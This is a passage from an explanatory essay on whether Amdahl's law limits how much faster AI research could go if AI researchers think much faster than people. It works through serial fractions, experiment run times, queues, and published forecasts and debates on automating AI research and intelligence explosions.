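The formula gives an accurate answer only if we use the right fraction for f. The researcher who rotates among three projects works on each for one day and then waits two days for its run. If she thinks 30 times faster, a cycle takes 2 days and 48 minutes (counting a day as 24 hours) instead of 3 days, so the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. But her idle share is 0%, and if we used that as f, the formula would predict a speed-up of 30.

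The one-week project from the first section is a less extreme example. Its serial fraction is 60%, so thinking 30 times faster would make the project 1.6 times faster. For the same week, using the elapsed waiting share of 40% instead would give a speedup of 2.4 times, and using the idle share of 20% would give 4.4 times.

### Finishing one project sooner or finishing more projects

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law* that people usually give a more powerful computer a bigger problem. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. The serial part was 0.4% to 0.8% of each program, so Amdahl's law would have limited the speed-up to between about 110 and 200. The team reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

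Their result was consistent with the law because, as they added processors, they also enlarged the problem, for example by simulating it in finer detail, which added parallel work but hardly any serial work. They then compared the time taken with the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. Gustafson thought this comparison was more realistic because users tend to adjust a problem to fit the time they have.

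Researchers who think faster have a similar choice. The researcher in the rotation example could use a 30-fold gain in at least three ways:

| What she does with the gain | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes each cycle of a project sooner | 3 days a cycle | 2.03 days a cycle | 1.5 times |
| Keeps one project to a three-day cycle but thinks for a full day in each | 32 days for this much thinking and one run | 3 days | 10.7 times |
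| Takes on as many projects as she can | 1 result a day | 30 results a day | 30 times |

The middle row follows Gustafson's method. The researcher does what used to be 30 days of thinking in one day, and the run takes another two. The same work would once have taken 32 days, which gives a speedup of 10.7. But she still gets only one result every three days, so the 10.7 is a gain in research only if 30 times as much thought makes that run correspondingly more useful.

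In the last row, the idle share does predict the gain in total output. The researcher was never idle, so her output can rise by the full factor of 30, but only if the cluster can hold 60 of her runs at once instead of two. Even then, no project finishes more than 1.5 times as fast, which matters when each experiment depends on the one before.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents. It argues that agents may let people handle more routine problems in the same time without helping them solve a new kind of problem much sooner.

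A company with a full cluster can still finish its most important project sooner. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's description of an AI company, the chips run one team's experiment while another team writes code. Suppose two teams share chips like this, each alternating between a week of coding and a week-long run. If coding took no time, the company could give all the chips to one team, which would get a result every week instead of every two weeks. Amdahl's law predicts this doubling for an f of 50%. The other project would stop and the company would still complete one run a week, so it would gain only to the extent that the first project was worth more than the second.

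Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a roughly 100-fold speed-up in coding would make algorithms improve five times as fast, partly through more flexible prioritisation. If the whole gain came from time saved on coding, coding would have to take up 81% of the time the research takes now. They don't claim that it does, so we can't use their estimate to work out how long the rest of the research takes.

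### Working backwards from a speed-up

The formula also works in reverse. If we know the speed-up S that a project would get when thinking is s times faster, we can rearrange Amdahl's law to find the serial fraction:

f = (1/S − 1/s) / (1 − 1/s).

Alan Karp and Horace Flatt introduced this way of assessing parallel computers in 1990, in *Measuring parallel processor performance*. It lets an engineer calculate a program's serial fraction from its running time, without inspecting the code, according to lecture slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute. An interviewer can similarly calculate the serial fraction of a researcher's work from the researcher's estimate of a speed-up.

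The natural starting point for the answers Forethought collected is s = 30, because each AI copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. If the 30 copies of each person could also divide all the thinking perfectly, s would be 900. The table gives the implied serial fraction for both values.

| Answer about the researcher's own project | Speed-up (S) | f if s = 30 | f if s = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1, "50% faster" | 1.5 | 66% | 67% |
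| The same answer, if it meant half the time | 2 | 48% | 50% |
| Researcher 2 | 2 to 10 | 48% to 7% | 50% to 10% |
| Researcher 3, main estimate | 8 to 11 | 9% to 6% | 12% to 9% |
| Researcher 3, fastest case | 35 to 120 | −0.5% to −2.6% | 2.7% to 0.7% |
| Researcher 4 | 10 | 7% | 10% |

The first two rows are two readings of the same answer. "50% faster" could mean that the project goes at 1.5 times its old speed or that it takes 50% less time, which is a speed-up of 2. Researcher 1 also expected three years of overall AI progress to take two, which fits 1.5 a little better. The implied serial fraction differs by 18 percentage points between the two readings. An interviewer could avoid the ambiguity by asking how many weeks the project would have taken.

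The choice of s hardly matters for the slower projects, because thinking takes up so little of the new duration either way. It matters more for the fast ones. A tenfold speed-up implies an f of 7% if the copies can't share the work and 10% if they can.

Researcher 3's fastest case is impossible if the only change is that thinking becomes 30 times faster. An eight-month project would then take at least eight days even if it contained no runs, but the researcher thought it might take two to seven days. The formula therefore gives a negative serial fraction, which no real project can have. Something else in the scenario must also have saved time. The extra copies could divide the work, or better choices could make some runs unnecessary. Either would be enough to explain the answer, and we can't tell from the estimate how much each contributed.

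The same thing happens in computing. Notes from Indiana University describe "superlinear" speed-ups, which are larger than the number of processors, and programs that slow down on more processors because coordination takes more time than the extra processors save. The Forethought interviewee worried about something similar in research, where extra workers all have to review each other's code. If adding workers made a project take longer, the formula would give a serial fraction above 100%.

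### What an implied serial fraction includes

A serial fraction that we work out from an interview covers everything the researcher expects to stay slow, including queues, approvals and delays that nobody mentioned, so it isn't a measurement of run time. It also reflects any improvements to the experiments that the researcher had in mind. For example, if runs now take up half of a project's time, but the researcher expects AI workers to halve the runs by removing bugs, the researcher's answer would imply an f of about 25%.

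Computer scientists have a similar problem measuring a program's serial share. *Which scaling rule applies to Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a complaint that the serial percentage "is not practically obtainable", although the law is correct in theory. An engineer can calculate a speed-up from two measured times, but the serial share depends on what the engineer counts. Counting only serial and parallel instructions leaves out all other overhead. Similarly, an analyst who adds up run times from a job log would leave out the time a project waits for someone to approve the next run. The analyst should count a run only if it is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines how soon the project can finish.

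One check would be to ask the same researcher about several values of s and compare the implied values of f. According to the Hasso Plattner Institute's slides, a program has an overhead problem if its implied serial fraction rises as engineers add processors. In a research project, f might rise with s because reviewing and coordinating the extra work takes more and more time, or fall because the researcher expects very fast thinkers to find ways to avoid the runs.

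The choice of formula could matter a lot, because formulas that agree about a small speed-up can disagree about a large one. If we treat Kwa's figures of 2.83 for a researcher's output and 1.77 for the overall pace as s and S, Amdahl's law gives a serial fraction, f, of 33%. With f fixed there, thinking 30 times faster would speed up research overall by a factor of 2.9, and instant thinking by about 3.1. But the formula Kwa used, which raises the speed-up of labour to the power of 0.55, gives 6.5 for thinking 30 times faster and has no upper limit. To get 6.5 from Amdahl's law, f would have to fall to about 12%. We can't tell from today's data which formula is right, since Kwa's numbers fit both.

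The interviewees' answers about overall AI progress are harder to convert into a serial fraction f. Researcher 4's tenfold speed-up for three years of progress implies an f of 7%, but the speed-up of 2.5 to 3.3 times for ten years implies 28% to 38%, so no single value fits both. Part of the reason may be that the imagined company would have less time to build up its computing power, which could slow it down even if each experiment took as long as before.

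### How small errors become large ones

Because the ceiling is 1/f, a small error in f matters most when f is small. If f is really 51% instead of 50%, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.96. If it is 11% instead of 10%, the ceiling falls from 10 to 9.1, and if it is 2% instead of 1%, the ceiling falls from 100 to 50. Gustafson called the curve "unforgivingly steep" near zero.

A guess that f is between 10% and 40% puts the ceiling anywhere from 2.5 to 10, a fourfold difference. Even a good study might leave a wide range. The sampling study of 50 people described earlier would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so if it measured f as 20%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 4 to 6.7.

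Another problem is that averaging the ceilings of several projects can overstate the ceiling for all of them together. Suppose two projects take equally long, and f is 10% for one and 50% for the other. Their ceilings are 10 and 2, which average 6. But if a team does one after the other and thinking takes no time, the first takes 10% of its original time and the second 50%. Together they take 30% of the original total, most of it spent on the second project, so the combined ceiling is about 3.3.

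If the team does both projects at the same time and needs both results, the combined ceiling is only 2, because the team has to wait for the slower one. The correct way to combine projects is to work out their new durations first and then calculate the speed-up, which gives longer projects more weight. If the project with an f of 50% originally took three times as long as the other, the ceiling for doing them in sequence would fall to 2.5.

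The Forethought answers show how much difference this makes. Four researchers estimated speed-ups for their own projects, and the midpoints of their ranges are 1.5, 6, 9.5 and 10, which average about 6.8. But if a company did these four projects in sequence, and each had originally taken equally long, the whole series would go only 3.9 times as fast, because Researcher 1's project, with a speed-up of only 1.5, would take up nearly two-thirds of the new total time.

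Uncertainty about a single project has the same effect. If f is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, the two possible ceilings, 10 and 2.5, average 6.25. A manager who wants to know when the project will finish should average the durations instead. With instant thinking, the project would on average take a quarter of its current time, a ceiling of 4.

### The dispute over applying the law to AI research

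People who expect AI to transform AI research disagree about whether Amdahl's law limits the speedup. The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argued that it does. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that AI systems will multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 5, then 25, then 250 and finally 2,000. According to the post, gains this large require AI to speed up nearly every detail of the work. AI research involves many activities besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some will be harder to automate than others.

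Research can become 25 times faster only if the parts that stay at their old speed take up at most 4% of its present duration. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered part of this objection. They imagined an AI system that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, in a case where carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. If the AI system chose experiments that were each worth three times as much, progress could triple even though every experiment took as long as before. That is more than the twofold gain that Amdahl's law seems to allow, because the law applies only when the work stays the same, and here the AI system changes which experiments are run.

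The post replied that research has many parts and people can't always work around a slow one, so research isn't simply the quality of experiments multiplied by the speed of running them. That seems right for some tasks. For example, if a company can't tell whether its model gives good legal advice, choosing better experiments on something else won't help much.

A commenter responded with an example from pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that it needs no computing. The commenter expected that mathematics would advance more than 1,000 times as fast if a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematical research also consists of many different activities, but variety alone does not cap the speedup if the workers are faster at all of them.

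In a comment quoted in the follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" has to outperform people at every task that would otherwise hold up the research. If AI can't do 5% of the work, research can go at most 20 times faster, but such a system doesn't yet meet the definition. Once a system does, human tasks no longer hold it back, and any remaining limits must come from outside the worker, such as the number of chips, the length of runs or the supply of data.

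The follow-up accepts this point about slow human tasks and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. It suggests instead that such capable systems may take longer to build. It still questions whether they could deliver such large gains with a fairly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the law differently. Its serial part is human thinking about unfamiliar problems, so an AI system that could do this thinking would remove the ceiling. The serial fraction as defined here already assumes that all human thinking and coding take no time, so Greenblatt's reply does not change it. If runs take up 20% of a project, a worker who is 30 times faster at every task speeds the project up only 4.4 times, unless that worker also reduces the run time needed.

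Chan and colleagues' question about slower researchers also has a counterpart in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It argues that if you think a company with fewer researchers and less time would make much less progress with the same total computing power, you should expect many fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more. A comment on the follow-up post describes a version of this company with 300 mediocre researchers who think and write code 100 times more slowly.

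As Researcher 1's project showed, slower thinking can slow research far more than faster thinking speeds it up. The table shows the effect of making thinking a hundred times faster or slower.

| Serial fraction | Thinking 100 times slower | Thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Takes about 90 times as long | Goes 9.2 times as fast |
| 50% | Takes about 50 times as long | Goes 2.0 times as fast |

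The slow company would get very little done in both projects, so agreeing that it would is almost no help in deciding which serial fraction is right. To infer a large gain from faster thinking, we also need a reason to believe that experiment runs won't become the main constraint soon after thinking speeds up.

The discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* includes a possible reason. The computing power used in machine learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from the early 2010s. If research worked well only with a narrow balance of thinking and computing, that growth should have upset the balance long ago. A commenter replied that this misrepresents the sceptics' view. They are concerned with the number of experiments close in size to the largest models of the day, which hasn't grown in the same way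 because the largest models have grown too.

The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether better thinking can replace computing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this replacement is easier in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. It concludes that there is a good chance computing won't slow a software-driven acceleration until its late stages. If so, f would fall as AI researchers improved, and a ceiling calculated from today's projects would be too low.

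## Would the waiting share stay the same if researchers became much faster?

The waiting share would probably change. Today's share comes from runs that people planned around their own pace, on computers they share with colleagues. Researchers who thought 30 times faster would plan different runs and submit many more of them. Some of these changes would shorten waits and others would lengthen them, so a serial fraction based on today's projects could be too high or too low.

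### Waits that people choose

People often let a run take a long time because they have no use for an earlier result. In the overnight example, a researcher starts a twelve-hour run at five in the afternoon and reads the result at nine the next morning. Suppose the run uses 8 chips. With 80 chips, it would finish in 100 minutes, at 6:40 p.m., but if she has gone home, she'll still read the result at nine. She has no reason to ask for the extra chips, which her colleagues would like to use.

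A record of her project would show a 12-hour run in every 24-hour cycle. With that serial fraction of 50%, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup from faster thinking to a factor of 2. But an AI researcher that never sleeps could ask for the 80 chips, which would cut the run to 7% of the old cycle and raise the limit to a factor of 14.4.

A team that meets once a week has little reason to shorten a six-day run. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that even medium-sized experiments at leading AI companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. An AI system could watch them and stop each one as soon as its outcome was clear.

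Researchers also have some choice over the size of their experiments. Designing a small test that answers the same question as a large one takes thought, so a busy researcher may prefer to submit the large one. If thinking took almost no time, she would design the small test more often. Some of Forethought's interviewees expected large gains from smaller or better-designed experiments, but others expected hardly any.

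Companies also choose which projects wait in the queue. A manager could eliminate one project's queue time by moving it to the front, but other projects would then wait longer.

### The shortest possible run

Some run time would remain however many researchers and chips the company had. Suppose the overnight run consists of 20,000 training steps. In each step, the computers pass some examples through the model, measure its error and adjust its parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin early. On eight chips, a step takes 2.16 seconds. On 80 chips it takes 0.3 seconds, and suppose that adding more chips doesn't help, because they would lose as much time exchanging data as they saved on computing. The shortest possible run is then

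20,000 × 0.3 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes.

The table shows the most that a researcher could get done in a day if her thinking took no time.

| Chips | Runs at once | Time per run | Results per day | Longest chain of dependent runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 12 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 80 | 1 | 100 minutes | 14 | 14 |
| 800 | 10 | 100 minutes | 140 | 14 |

With eight chips, the researcher waits mainly because computers are scarce, and 72 more chips would remove most of the wait. The wait that remains with 80 chips is due to steps that depend on each other. Another 720 chips would bring ten times as many results, which is useful if she has ten separate ideas to test. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, she would still get through only 14 experiments a day.

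A researcher who thought 30 times as fast as a person would experience 100 minutes as 50 hours, so she would look for ways to shorten the run. She could use a smaller model with quicker steps, start from a partly trained model, or put more examples into each step and take fewer steps. She could also stop after 8,000 steps, or 40 minutes, if the answer was already clear. Each of these changes the experiment, so she would need some reason to believe it would still give the same answer. Faster chips would shorten the original experiment, but someone has to design, manufacture and install them.

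### Why faster researchers might wait longer

Researchers can currently fill much of their waiting time with other work. The researcher who rotates among three projects is never idle, because each project's two-day run gives her time to work on the other two. If her part of each project shrank from a day to an hour, she would need 49 projects to stay busy around the clock. Few researchers have 49 projects worth doing, so much of the waiting time they now fill with other work would become idle time.

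Faster researchers would also lengthen the queues. In the simplest textbook model, a single machine handles runs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. The average time in the queue is

average run time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. If runs take an hour on average and the machine is busy half the time, people queue for an hour. If they submit 80% more runs, the machine is busy 90% of the time and they queue for nine hours. A cluster with many machines has shorter queues at the same level of use, but its queues also grow steeply as it fills up.

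AIs that do research need chips to run on, in addition to the chips their experiments use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a July 2026 announcement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on experiments depends on the starting share, which isn't in the quotation. Growth from 0.1% to 10% would leave most of the chips for experiments, but growth from 0.5% to 50% would leave only half. Forethought's thought experiment excluded this problem by giving the AI copies separate chips.

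One of Forethought's interviewees also pointed out that some results appear only in large models. Large runs would make up more of the remaining work once AI researchers had finished the small ones quickly. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which may be too weak to learn either.

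The same commenter accepted that a company might get around this by aiming for a smaller final model, as another participant had suggested, so that its experiments could be smaller too. The company might use about 1,000 times less training computation, a loss equivalent to a bit over four years of improvements in algorithms. This would be worthwhile if research on smaller models went fast enough to make up for that loss.

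### From coding 100 times faster to research 5 times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast from April 2025 shows how much the answer depends on changes to the experiments. They imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the coding in AI research but leaves most decisions about experiments to people. By definition, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. They put the total speed-up in coding at about 100 times, because it also helps to have more coders and to replace average coders with the best.

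The rest of the work hardly gets faster. People still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland list four ways a company could benefit from nearly free coding and one drawback, and guess how each would affect the speed of research, but they don't estimate what share of the time this remaining work takes.

| Change | Guessed effect on research speed | How it works |
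|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 times | The most important team can use most of the chips for a while |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times | Teams find cheaper versions of their tests and do more research that needs few chips |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 times | AI systems catch bugs beforehand, watch runs, stop them early and use the chips more fully |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times | One experiment tests more variables or rules out more explanations |
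| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 times | Copies of one AI system share its blind spots |

Combining these ranges in a simulation gives a speed-up of 5.8 times, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They settle on 5 and call it "just a guess". This estimate could be too low, because the coder might also help to choose experiments or build better training environments for new models. It could be too high if planning and analysis hold up the work sooner than expected.

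Flexible prioritisation has the largest effect. Suppose a company's most valuable team has 20% of the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving the team all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team was coding. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and five times the chips could make it about five times faster.

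Their guess of 1.5 implies a waiting share. If five times the chips make runs five times shorter and save no other time, runs must now take up about 42% of the team's time:

1 / (0.58 + 0.42/5) ≈ 1.5.

By Amdahl's law, even if coding accounts for all of the other 58%, making it 100 times faster would make the team just under 2.4 times as fast, which is half the speedup in the forecast.

The time saved on coding might bring the company as a whole no extra results. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a cluster that is always busy, so it can't complete more experiments in a week if the experiments stay the same. The fivefold gain then has to come from choosing more valuable experiments, using less compute for each one, or learning more from each one. A calculation that holds the waiting share and the experiments fixed leaves out all three.

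Some of the gain also depends on why the team is waiting. Five times the chips would speed up the overnight run on eight chips almost fivefold. They wouldn't speed up the run that already takes 100 minutes on 80 chips, so to use the extra chips, the team would need four more experiments worth running at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of five times assumes that the team can use all the extra chips productively.

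*TasteVal* (2026) attempts to measure AI systems' research taste, meaning how well they choose and design experiments. It estimates that the progress an AI system gets from a given amount of experimental computing doubles with every 4.6-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. One earlier set of assumptions for the AI Futures Model, the successor to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, had progress doubling about every 8 points.

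With the new estimate, improvements in taste alone make AI's contribution to research double faster and faster in 88% of the model's simulations, up from 51%. This assumes that the parts of research taste that *TasteVal* didn't measure behave similarly. Better taste also saves computing more reliably than it saves time. If a researcher skips five useless experiments that would have run side by side, she frees five sets of chips, but her project finishes sooner only if it would otherwise have waited for those chips.

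### Companies with slower and faster researchers

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post mainly by Ryan Greenblatt with help from Lifland, compares three imaginary companies. Each has the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, a common AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
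| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 from AI systems not needing nights or weekends off.

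Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp in the same ways that NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp, so he argues that it should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why making researchers better and faster would stop helping at about the level of today's staff.

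Under Amdahl's law, slowing down the thinking in a project can do far more harm than speeding it up does good. Greenblatt responds by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose researchers are only as good as our median. They could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that becoming as fast as us would hardly help them. Unless we have specific evidence that faster thinking stops helping at our speed, we should suspect that we're making the same mistake.

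Run times may be the evidence he asks for, since a computer's speed doesn't depend on how fast its users think. The 100-minute run would feel like two minutes to the aliens, who would rarely have to wait for anything, and like three and a half days to AutomatedCorp's researchers. The aliens would therefore have good reason to expect large gains from thinking faster, while AutomatedCorp's researchers would already be losing much of the benefit to waiting.

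Another objection is that companies adapt their research to the balance between people and computers. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and a commenter asked what anyone would do with that many. It couldn't finish a normal pretraining run, which takes longer than a week. If AI research had always been done by companies like SlowCorp, they would have learned to spread training over far more chips, perhaps finishing it in a day, and would have automated more of the routine testing. Much of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from using methods that suit NormalCorp, so that disadvantage is weak evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

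The post already addresses part of this by telling readers to ignore any difficulty SlowCorp has in spreading its work over more chips. Greenblatt pointed to the ten-million-fold growth in computing power, and the commenter replied that this growth took years, so the field had time to adapt.

AutomatedCorp would have time to adapt as well. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson borrows an idea from the economist Chad Jones. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce without buying machines, the new workers get in each other's way, but over the years the factory reorganises to make better use of them. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This adaptation makes SlowCorp a poor guide to AutomatedCorp's gains, and is also a reason to expect AutomatedCorp to wait less than today's projects suggest.

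Neither side of this argument deals with dependent steps, which can't start until earlier ones finish. If the table is read literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five years on a single training run in a tenth of a calendar year. The post therefore tells readers to ignore this advantage too. A commenter suggested instead imagining that all three companies have ten million chips, with SlowCorp's running 50 times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. Each company could then complete one normal year's worth of dependent steps.

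This version makes the comparison fairer. For a 20-fold speed-up, AutomatedCorp would have to match a year of NormalCorp's progress in about 18 calendar days. That is enough time for about 260 of the 100-minute runs, one after another, but not for a single three-month training run. If NormalCorp's progress depended on such a run, AutomatedCorp would have to make the same progress another way.

### Research that has to happen in order

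Trammell's July 2026 argument centres on dependent steps. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Economic models of automated research usually leave out this limit, because in them doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

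Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be divided up without limit. One is the serial depth of experiments, which he thinks only technological advances such as faster chips can overcome. The other is that researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Coordination should be easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but not an unlimited one.

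Better tools can let more researchers usefully work at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, dividing up the work won't hold back progress. If they improve more slowly, AI progress may still accelerate, but less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

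The outcome therefore depends on how quickly such tools improve, which Trammell says "has barely been studied". He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT (a small open-source language model) more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Beyond some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then see whether better coordination tools raised that size.

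The result would be hard to interpret unless the experimenters also varied the number of chips. If 100 agents do no better than ten sharing the same chips, they may just be short of chips. If they do no better even when each agent has its own chips, coordination or steps that depend on earlier ones must be holding them back. Trammell's underlying paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training, to see which ones people could have discovered at the same time and which became useful only after an earlier one.

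People call both scarce computers and dependent steps a "compute bottleneck", so the two are easy to confuse. Davidson's post is mostly about scarce computers. He calculates that if AI research resembled other parts of the economy, unlimited thinking with a fixed supply of chips would make software progress only 2 to 100 times faster, depending on the economic estimate used. He finds a limit below 10 times implausible because abundant thinking could greatly improve the choice and design of experiments. He adds that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

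In the comments, Davidson treats dependent experiments as a separate problem, where the limit is how many experiments a company can run per day. He doubts that this would prevent a tenfold speed-up, because the same reasoning would imply that expanding research in other sciences is useless beyond a certain point, which he thinks has never happened. But he accepts that the problem will apply to some extent, and notes that Greenblatt's main counterargument, the huge past growth in computing power, doesn't address it.

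A minimum run time matters even more when AI systems improve their own successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" to mean the length of one round of improvement. He discusses a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The model predicts infinitely many doublings within four years.

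If no doubling could take less than a month, the first six would take 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 1 months. Only those six would fit into the four years, and they would make computers 64 times faster. After that, there would be 12 doublings a year. Ord proves that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, no matter how much each round improves the AI. He expects the time needed to train a new model to reach such a minimum.

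Growth could still be faster than exponential, because a minimum generation time doesn't limit how much AI improves in each round. Some rounds are also much shorter than others. Ord's examples include AI systems that fine-tune themselves or rewrite the software they run in, neither of which requires a new pretraining run. A company whose pretraining runs still took three months could go through many of these shorter rounds during each run, as long as they kept producing improvements.
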